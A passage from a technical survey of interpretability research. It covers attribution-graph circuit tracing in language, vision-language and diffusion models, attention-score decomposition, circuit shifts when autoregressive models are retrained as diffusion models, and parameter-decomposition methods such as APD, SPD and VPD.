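Anthropic released the tracing method as an open-source library, described in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Users can compute a graph for an open-weight model, explore it in a browser and change its features. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind worked together on replications and extensions.

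Training the cross-layer transcoder takes the most computing resources, because each feature needs a separate output vector for every later layer. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) made this easier with *CLT-Forge*, an open library that divides the features among several GPUs and compresses the stored activations. They trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8, which means about 80% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt and the rest to error nodes. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. The 0.8 and 0.61 scores come from different models and prompts, so they don't show that the open transcoder is better.

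In 2026, Draye and colleagues could cite only a few studies that had used cross-layer transcoders, one of which replicated GPT-2's circuit for comparing years. Most outside researchers use ordinary transcoders. Some of the findings seem to carry over between models, since the two-step circuit for state capitals looks similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the much smaller Gemma-2 2B.

### Does planning depend on size?

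Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. By their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning), and the same representation causes it to write a context that fits that word or concept (backward planning). They argue that predicting a later word from a model's activations isn't enough to show planning, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without any plan.

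The simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Performance improved with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activated features for the right article. Switching off the planning features made the models less likely to use "an" where it was correct. On sentences that a model had got wrong, setting these features to five times their normal activation made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The interventions had almost no effect on "a", probably because the models choose it by default.

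Planning features such as "accountant" promote "an" largely through intermediate features, rather than by raising its score directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while freezing all the other features. The effect became much smaller and was harmful as often as it was helpful.

Couplets gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme, but it mostly seemed to find the rhyme only towards the end of the second line. At that point, features for "near the end of a line" caused it to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

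To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and injected those for another. The largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The researchers next removed the last word from the second lines and asked the steered models to finish them. The models were no more likely to find the new rhyme when the line had been written with its features injected than when it had been written without them, so they apparently hadn't prepared the line for its ending.

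Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after they run out of easier ways to improve their predictions. That would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its lines and Qwen-3 rarely does. But the experiments also differ, because Lindsey and colleagues injected whole words, while Hanna and Ameisen injected sounds. A line needs much less preparation to end in any word that rhymes with "stayed" than to end in "rabbit".

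A small minority of the couplet graphs contained features for specific upcoming words. When Hanna and Ameisen injected these features into the openings of simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night". This suggests that the models plan a few words ahead, although the result depended on the strength of the injection.

### From an image to a sentence

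Yang, Xiong and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, 2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a 4-billion-parameter Google model that takes images and text and produces text. An image encoder turns each image into 256 vectors, which the language model processes alongside the prompt. The researchers trained an ordinary transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers.

Image vectors contain no words that could help people label a feature, so Yang and colleagues used heat maps of the image encoder's attention to estimate which part of a picture each vector represents. They admit that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

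In their clearest experiment, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet". They then suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those they had found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the final output changed to concepts related to Earth. Features that combine a visual pattern with a meaning appeared only from about layer 20. Earlier features mostly dealt with either images or text.

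Yang and colleagues also traced a well-known error, in which the model is given an image of a six-fingered hand and counts five fingers. In their account, features for "hand" are so strong that they activate "five" and outweigh the visual evidence for six. Given an image of "1+2", the model activated visual features for "3" in its middle layers, so it may do part of the sum with visual features. They concede that they can't easily distinguish features that carry out such a calculation from features that represent its result.

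These results are preliminary. The researchers ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the results don't directly confirm how the original model works. They judged the effects qualitatively and studied only one model. A single graph took 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, but finding out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took another 20 GPU-hours.

### Why a head looked there

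Frozen attention is the biggest gap in the original method. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the name. An induction head would explain why the model attended to that token, because "Sally" came after an earlier "Aunt", but the graph leaves this out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs were essentially useless for many prompts of this kind.

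Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the problem four months later. If the residual streams at the query and key positions are sums of features with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the attention score splits into pairs:

$$x_qW_{QK}x_k^{\top}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_iW_{QK}v_j^{\top}\big)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

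Each term measures how much one query feature and one key feature together contribute to the head's attention score. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 such terms to rank per head for every pair of positions.

The researchers also needed to know which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid this, they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. However, this makes edges through MLP layers nonlinear, so they may be more specific to the prompt.

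In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match at "Sally", the model stopped copying and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to do this in 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Self-repair was probably part of the reason they needed so many, because fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the other heads.

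The method also helped explain how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The attention heads that select option B respond to "correct answer" features on that option's tokens. Kamath and colleagues weakened these features on option B and added them to another option, and the model's answer changed in ways that supported their account. They couldn't work out how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the connections from the question.

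Kamath and colleagues examined how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that one group of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. When they replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads alone, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the stated one. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18+5=23, so the model may be able to recognise a correct answer without calculating it.

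### What stays hidden

The scores for pairs of features explain why a head attended to a position, but how much it attends there also depends on its scores for other positions. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something suppressed its score for every other name, and researchers still have to search for such effects by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left the role of word order for later work. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts.

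Error nodes are a more basic obstacle because nothing in the graph explains them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, which the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is least reliable on unusual inputs like this one.

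Many graphs include a supernode, a group of features labelled as promoting one word, even though the model may have no single signal for that word. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In larger transcoders, the features were even narrower. A supernode with the same label may therefore consist of quite different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

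The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though these can matter to the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar people switch them off. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are therefore missing from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppression by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This worked because they already suspected what to look for among the transcoder's tens of millions of inactive features.

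## Circuits across denoising steps, 2026

Mazur and colleagues adapted circuit tracing to the four-step diffusion transformer FLUX.1[schnell]. Their method, DifFRACT, again uses transcoders and frozen attention weights, but it also has to handle separate streams for the prompt and the image, and a model that uses the same weights at every noise level.

### One transcoder per block and stream

In the first 19 of FLUX's 57 blocks, called double-stream blocks, the prompt and image have separate MLP layers and interact only through joint attention. The other 38 blocks use shared weights for both. Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, for a total of 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each. Each feature therefore belongs to either the prompt stream or the image stream.

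The input to an MLP layer changes as the noise clears, so each transcoder also receives the noise level $t$. It uses $t$ to rescale and shift the input $x$ before the features read it:

$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\odot\big(1+\text{scale}(t)\big)+\text{shift}(t),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{mod}}+b_{\text{enc}})$$

The researchers retrained the transcoders of two blocks without this step. In the text stream, one transcoder then had about twice the error, and the other needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features to reach a similar error. The image transcoders did about as well without it.

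FLUX also multiplies each MLP output by a list of numbers, called a gate, before adding it to the residual stream. The gate depends on the noise level and on a CLIP summary of the prompt. Both are fixed within one graph, so the gate is a constant there. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target is

$$A_{s\to\text{target}}=z_s\,(g\odot\text{gate})^{\top}d_s$$

where $d_s$ is the direction the source writes and $g$ measures how strongly the target responds to a change in the stream just after the source's block. A single backward pass from the target gives $g$ at every position. Because joint attention mixes the streams, a pass that starts at an image feature also reaches the prompt, and the graph gets edges from prompt to image and from image to prompt.

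At three blocks, transcoders reproduced the MLP output as well as, or slightly better than, SAEs of the same design with the same number of active features. When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLP layers at once, the finished latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in fine detail.

### From one red feature to a circuit

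FLUX tends to draw a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues traced this to an image-stream feature at layer 10 that fires on red regions of any object. They use a graph to explain the feature's input before the ReLU. This input is an exact sum of contributions and is informative even when the feature is off. In an invented example, features on the words "stop sign" contribute 5, features for "white" contribute −3, and everything else contributes −0.5. The total is 1.5, so the red feature fires despite the prompt.

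The researchers build such a graph in five steps:

1. Run a backward pass from the target and keep every source that contributes at least 0.001.
2. Rank the sources by their estimated influence on the target, and run a backward pass from each of the top 50 to find their own sources.
3. Repeat until the graph has used 1,000 backward passes, then move the contributions of unexplored features into error nodes.
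4. Add up each feature's contributions over all positions, so that a feature active on 200 image patches becomes one node.
5. In each stream, keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains.

This takes about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU. The table gives median sizes for 51 graphs of image-stream features.

| Stage | Nodes | Edges |
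|---|---|---|
| Separate node for each position | 10,356 | 1,442,714 |
| Positions merged | 900 | 272,805 |
| Pruned | 310 | 16,297 |

Nobody can read 16,297 edges, so the researchers inspected 50 to 100 nodes per graph and grouped similar features by hand.

In the pruned graphs for image features, learned features supplied an average of 46% of the input being explained. Error nodes supplied 30%, the raw embeddings of prompt and image supplied 12%, and thresholds and pruning removed the rest. The graphs explained text features much better, at 84%. The researchers also tested the graphs' predictions by ablating influential features in the original model. The predictions had an average rank correlation with the real effects of 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets, compared with the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found in a similar test on a language model.

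Each graph covers one feature at one step, and only in the first 16 blocks. The red feature's graph therefore omits the 41 later blocks that turn the feature's activity into a red sign.

### The prompt acts first

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps to see how circuits change. They then repeated the analysis at matching noise levels in two other generators, FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table shows the percentage of influence in the graphs that came from the image stream, with the rest coming from the prompt.

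| Model | Pure noise | About 75% noise | About 50% noise | About 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 10.1 | 71.4 | 88.9 | 94.6 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 22.1 | 80.4 | 89.2 | 93.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 8.5 | 31.0 | 43.8 | 63.9 |

In FLUX.1[schnell], most of the change happened between the first and second steps. Edges between the two streams also became rarer, falling from 14.9% of all edges to 2.0%. The low starting value is partly trivial, because at first the image contains only noise. But the shift fits the experiment in which suppressing "cat" features removed the cat only when done in the first two steps. Researchers had already found, without analyzing circuits, that diffusion models rely on the prompt mostly at the start.

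The features suggest that content moves from the prompt to the image as depth increases. In a selection of features from three blocks, text features at layer 6 fired on phrases such as "crochet teddy bear", while most of those at layer 18 fired on the token that marks the end of the prompt. Image features fired on edges and colours at layer 6, and on bicycles, hands, shadows and reflections at layer 12. At layer 18, one fired on the tables and floors that support a scene. Colour features at layer 6 peaked in the first two denoising steps, and features for lines and grids peaked in the last two.

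### Which object goes on the left

Mazur and colleagues found their case studies by inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. That guards against reporting only successes, but the cases aren't a representative sample of what FLUX does.

One case concerns how the model binds objects to positions. For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of a red image feature contained three text features for "left" and none for "right". When the researchers swapped the two objects in the prompt, the counts reversed. The "left" features fired on the whole phrase "red house on the left", so the text stream already links the object to its position. The graph starts after T5 has encoded the prompt, so it can't show whether T5 or FLUX made this link. In Wang, Fan and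 Pan's small models, T5 did much of the binding.

The researchers tested the features by scaling their activations. Multiplying "right" by 10 and "left" by −10 put the red object in the right half of the picture 85% of the time. Multiplying only "left" by −10 did so 39% of the time. The opposite pair of changes did not change the layout in 97.5% of pictures, as expected for an object already on the left. The usable range was narrow. A factor of 3 changed almost nothing, and a factor of 30 made the picture unrecognisable in 59 of 80 cases.

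### A white stop sign

Based on the stop-sign graph, Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three text features for things that are usually red. They tested this on prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 pictures each. The unmodified model used the requested colour in 16.7% of them. Suppressing only the red feature fixed a minority of the pictures, while suppressing all four features gave the requested colour in 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt.

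Four features might work better than one simply because they change more of the model. The researchers therefore compared the graph's three companion features with three chosen by other rules, on eight prompts with 30 pictures each. One person labelled all the pictures. Every intervention used a factor of −80, far outside the features' normal range.

| How the three companions were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
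|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| No companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's features produced the right colour 5.4 percentage points more often than the simple co-activation rule's, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects, though that result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. They destroyed about 33 objects in total, and 30 of those were blue strawberries, the entire set for that prompt. A strawberry may need to be red to be recognisable. The eight prompts also included three on which the graph's features had already worked.

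The advantage was larger in the other two generators. In FLUX.1[dev], the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of pictures that were red without intervention, compared with 62.7% for co-activation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects in both generators, though they still destroyed a third in Stable Diffusion. A vision-language model, rather than people, assigned these labels.

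### Bats, dogs and the people who labelled them

Graphs can also reveal features that influence an object without firing on its name. For "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues found five features that fire on "baseball bat" and five context features that fire on words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the first group replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of pictures. Suppressing the context features left a plain wooden stick in 87.5% of pictures, according to annotators.

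That figure depends on who labels the pictures. Across the ten blind experiments, people labelled 4,099 pairs of pictures, and the vision-language model then relabelled them. In four of the five experiments with three annotators, the model agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The exception was the bat experiment, where the model still labelled many of the stick-like objects as clear bats and put the context result at 37.5%. The effect was still larger than for the first group of features, but its size is uncertain.

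A text feature that fires on "dog" has many negative edges, including some to cat features, so it may keep cats out of pictures of dogs. Reversing this feature alone never produced a cat. Suppressing only the dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in just one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures. The researchers used weaker factors for the combined intervention than for the separate ones, so they don't claim to have isolated the text feature's effect.

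Tracing also helped identify a more precise feature to change. Suppressing a reflection feature at layer 12 removed reflections but often deformed the water. In that feature's graph, an earlier feature at layer 11 contributed about ten times as much as any other source. Suppressing the layer 11 feature left the surface intact in 38 of the 44 pictures where the reflection weakened or disappeared, compared with 18 of 48 for the layer 12 feature. Only one person labelled these pictures, and the vision-language model classified only 16 reflections as weakened, instead of 44.

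### Leaking colours, wrong counts and "without"

In colour leakage, one object takes on another's colour. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of a blue image feature contained a few red text features, with contributions 10 to 100 times weaker than the main ones. Mazur and colleagues amplified such features 30-fold on 16 prompts. The blue object turned red in 25% of pictures, and the surroundings turned red instead in 62.5%. So these features can cause leakage when they are strong enough. The experiment doesn't show that they cause it at their normal strength. Showing that would require suppressing them in pictures where colours had leaked.

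For counting, the researchers found an image feature that was five times as active for five apples as for one, but about equally active for five and three. The text stream didn't represent "five" precisely either. On "five red apples", features for every number from two to eight were active. The researchers then asked for five objects and amplified one number at a time:

| Amplified number | Average number of objects |
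|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Larger numbers produced more objects, but amplifying "five" moved the count away from five. FLUX seems to represent relative amounts better than exact ones.

FLUX almost always failed to follow negation. Given "a room without a cat", it left out the cat in only 8.75% of pictures. The text stream contained features that activate on "without" and "empty", but amplifying them raised the figure only to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat every time. The researchers conclude that the text stream represents the negation but does not transmit it to the image. A feature for emptiness is weak evidence for this, because the model could represent an empty room without representing that the cat specifically should be absent.

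### Layers that carry stereotypes

Diffusion transformers also add attributes that the prompt doesn't specify, such as a gender for each occupation. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers responsible in FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3. They generated two pictures from the same noise, using prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race. Early in denoising, they copied one layer's output at the image positions from the second run into the first. They then measured how closely the resulting picture resembled the second one.

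A few layers had much more effect than the rest: layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX, and layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues propose that the early layers set the rough structure, a middle layer (18 in FLUX, 3 in Stable Diffusion 3) reads the attribute from the prompt, and late layers spread it across the image. They infer these roles mostly from attention patterns, so the roles are less certain than the locations. Three of the four FLUX layers lie beyond the 16 blocks that Mazur and colleagues traced, so their graphs would miss much of this process.

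The prompts in this test name the gender or race, so the test locates where a stated attribute affects the picture. This may not be where the model introduces a stereotype when the prompt leaves the attribute out.

Chen and colleagues also found signs of feedback from the image to the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text vectors for a neutral prompt soon became more similar to those for the stereotyped version than to those for the opposite version. A bias in the text encoder could explain this shift. But when the researchers changed only the image vectors, the text vectors moved away from the stereotype, so the image influences how the model represents the prompt.

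To reduce the bias, they learned a direction for each attribute and added it at the selected layers. They used an automatic classifier to identify the group each face belonged to, then scored the results from 0 (every face in one group) to 1 (all groups equally common). For gender, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.600 in FLUX and from 0.113 to 0.597 in Stable Diffusion 3.

Adding directions at random layers of Stable Diffusion 3 raised the gender score to 0.430, about two thirds of the improvement from adding them at the selected layers. The result for race was similar. Intervening at the selected layers works better, but a large part of the benefit doesn't depend on finding them.

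### When a language model learns to denoise

Denoising can also produce text. A masked diffusion language model starts with placeholder tokens where the answer should be and fills them in over several steps. Each position can use the text on both sides of it, not only the text before it. Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often retrain an existing autoregressive one.

In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied how retraining an autoregressive model as a masked diffusion model changes its circuits. They compared Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with the diffusion models made from them, Dream and DiffuLLaMA respectively. Two of their tasks, identifying the indirect object and completing a range of years with a later year, depend mainly on earlier text. The other two depend on the whole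 sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 9 for 24. In infilling, it must supply a missing phrase that fits the text before and after it.

For each task, the researchers used EAP-IG to score the connections (edges) in both models and kept the 1,000 strongest from each. They reported how much the two sets overlapped, and the table converts that overlap to an approximate number of shared edges. The average layer is weighted by the influence EAP-IG assigns to each layer.

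| Task | Models | Shared edges out of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen, Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen, Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
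| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

The clearest result is the change in depth. On Countdown and infilling, the important computation moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs. It moved 4 to 6 layers earlier on the year task and slightly later on the indirect-object task. This pattern held for circuits of 50 to 1,000 edges.

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves circuits for tasks that depend on earlier text and reorganises those for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The shared edges fit this conclusion less well than the depths do, because Dream kept more of Qwen's edges for infilling than for the indirect-object task, and DiffuLLaMA kept few of LLaMA's edges on any task.

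The best evidence that a mechanism survived comes from the indirect-object task. Removing the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing equally many unshared edges left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, nearly all the old connections dropped out of the top 1,000. Ablating the newly important early layers harmed performance much more than ablating late or random parts, so those early layers matter to the answer.

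Individual components also became less specialised. In Qwen and LLaMA, a few attention heads strongly favoured people's names on the indirect-object task. DiffuLLaMA also had such heads, but their preference was weaker, and Dream's most important components often favoured other proper nouns. The researchers found these preferences by multiplying each component's output by the unembedding matrix. They treat the results only as a diagnostic, since a component can affect the answer through later layers without favouring any particular word.

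All the circuits come from prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly. Dream solved 47.7% of the Countdown puzzles and Qwen 23.6%, but both solved only about 20%, so the comparison leaves out the puzzles that only Dream solved, where a new mechanism would be most interesting. Retraining also changed the training data, the objective and the direction of attention together, so Kong and colleagues can't attribute the shift to denoising itself. Their scores combine the denoising steps, so they don't show whether Dream uses the same circuit for the first tokens it fills in as for the last.

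## Decomposing the weights, and training models to be sparse, 2025 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn their features from activations, which depend on the text a model reads as well as on the model. A feature for Arabic script might therefore reflect the text more than what the model does with it. Heap and colleagues' results on random transformers gave a concrete reason for this worry. But a model's weights are the same for every input, so some researchers have tried to split the weights of existing models into separate mechanisms, while others have trained new models whose weights are easier to interpret.

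### Weights as a sum of parts

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, $\theta^*$. They write this list as a sum of lists of the same length, called parameter components, and hope that each component is one mechanism. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue might be spread over many neurons in several layers, but ideally they would form one component. Deleting that component shouldn't change the output on inputs where the network doesn't use this fact.

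There are endless ways to split a list of numbers into a sum. The researchers' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), narrows the choice by training the components $P_c$ on three losses:

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*,\sum_c P_c\Big),\qquad L_{\text{minimality}}=D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{simplicity}}=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\;\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

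The first loss makes the components add up to the original weights. For the second, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on input $x$, and keeps only the $k$ most important. Their sum, $\kappa(x)$, has to produce the same output as the whole network, and $D$ measures the difference. The third uses the singular values $\lambda$ of each component's matrix in layer $l$, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. With $p$ below 1, it favours components that use few directions and few layers. Without this third loss, a single component containing the whole network would satisfy the other two.

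Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew, including the one that stores five features in two dimensions. If the five directions have length 1, its weight matrix is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31\\0&0.95&0.59&-0.59&-0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

When only feature 1 is active, the network needs only the first column of $W$, because the other four contribute only interference, which the bias and the ReLU remove. The correct components are therefore five matrices that each contain one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix factorisations can't find all five, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two components.

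APD found all five. The components' columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. Training was also very brittle in this small network, and the researchers had to change how they calculated attributions to get the result.

### Removing parts by random amounts

APD is expensive because every component is as large as the network, so 100 components take up 100 times its memory. It also needs the right value of $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into subcomponents that read one direction and write one direction:

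$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$$

A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, but a subcomponent of it needs only 3,840 numbers.

SPD replaces $k$ with a small network for each subcomponent, which predicts its causal importance $g_c(x)$. This number is 1 if the subcomponent is essential on input $x$ and 0 if removing it makes no difference. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

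$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can take any strength from 0 to 1. The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1L_{\text{all layers}}+\beta_2L_{\text{one layer}}+\beta_3\sum_c|g_c|^p$$

The two middle terms measure how much the output changes when the random removals affect every layer at once or one layer at a time. The last term pushes the importance values towards zero.

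The random strengths guard against wrongly treating subcomponents as unimportant when their effects cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged. But with random strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, the output changes by $2.7-0.6=2.1$, so the training penalises treating both as unimportant.

On the network with five features, the cosine similarity rose to 1.000 and the columns were too short by less than 1%. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a layer that copies its two-dimensional input unchanged. A transcoder could keep splitting such a layer into more features as its dictionary grew. SPD used two of the 20 subcomponents available for the layer, the correct number. APD failed on this network.

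SPD also corrected an earlier result. Braun and colleagues had trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, and APD split its output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD instead found that the matrix is a single mechanism that acts as a whole on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen $k$. That result had looked plausible, so a poor setting can go unnoticed when nobody knows the true mechanism. SPD also split the matrix into roughly one part per function when the researchers set $\beta_3$ too high, although this time the error was detectable from the high reconstruction loss.

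### A language model in 10,000 parts

The largest language model decomposed this way by May 2026 had 67 million parameters and four layers. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained it on general text and split all its weight matrices except the embedding and unembedding. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a stricter test to SPD. It removes unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. It also penalises subcomponents that are active too often.

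About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The table shows the model's loss with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
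| Unimportant ones reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts add up to nearly the whole model, but the few that VPD marks as important on each input perform like a much weaker model. Results were worse in the worst-case test, which searches for damaging removals. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160, when the output was unrelated to the original's. The researchers reply that complete robustness to such a search wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

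The number of subcomponents VPD used stayed about the same when the researchers made between half and four times as many available, while the number of transcoder features grew with the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that the subcomponents don't depend on an arbitrary choice of size, which was a serious problem for SAEs. VPD also lost less performance than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained with matching objectives.

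VPD can also split attention layers, which transcoders do not. In layer 1, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token, interact most strongly between nearby tokens, and do so in several heads at once. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query subcomponents had little effect. Earlier researchers would have attributed this behavior to a single previous-token head.

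### Six parts that suffice, and 150 that matter

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. When they asked only that the chosen subcomponents produce "her" with everything else switched off, six were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. The six form two paths:

- Two subcomponents in the first MLP layer detect "princess", and two in the last attention layer carry the information that she is female to the position of "lost".
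- Two subcomponents in a later MLP layer respond to "lost" and raise the scores of pronouns such as "her".

The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they are an incomplete explanation because they don't suppress other paths that would produce different words. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to switch the other subcomponents partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A graph chosen to withstand this search had 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" was 0.443 in the worst case. The researchers traced its two main paths and didn't try to explain the rest.

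They argue that the same problem probably affects much of the circuit literature, because most circuit-finding methods never test adversarial combinations of the omitted parts. The objection resembles Wang and colleagues' completeness test, but it is harder to satisfy. It is also harder to interpret, since an adversarial combination may never occur when the model runs normally.

To test whether the method was useful, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. In a separate hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, the best results came from retraining only the one subcomponent whose label mentioned German and nothing else. In *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the VPD researchers call their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". There is little evidence for that claim so far. Llama-3.1-8B,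 in which Feucht and colleagues found the addition neurons, has more than 100 times as many parameters as the model in the emoticon test.

### Training with most weights at zero

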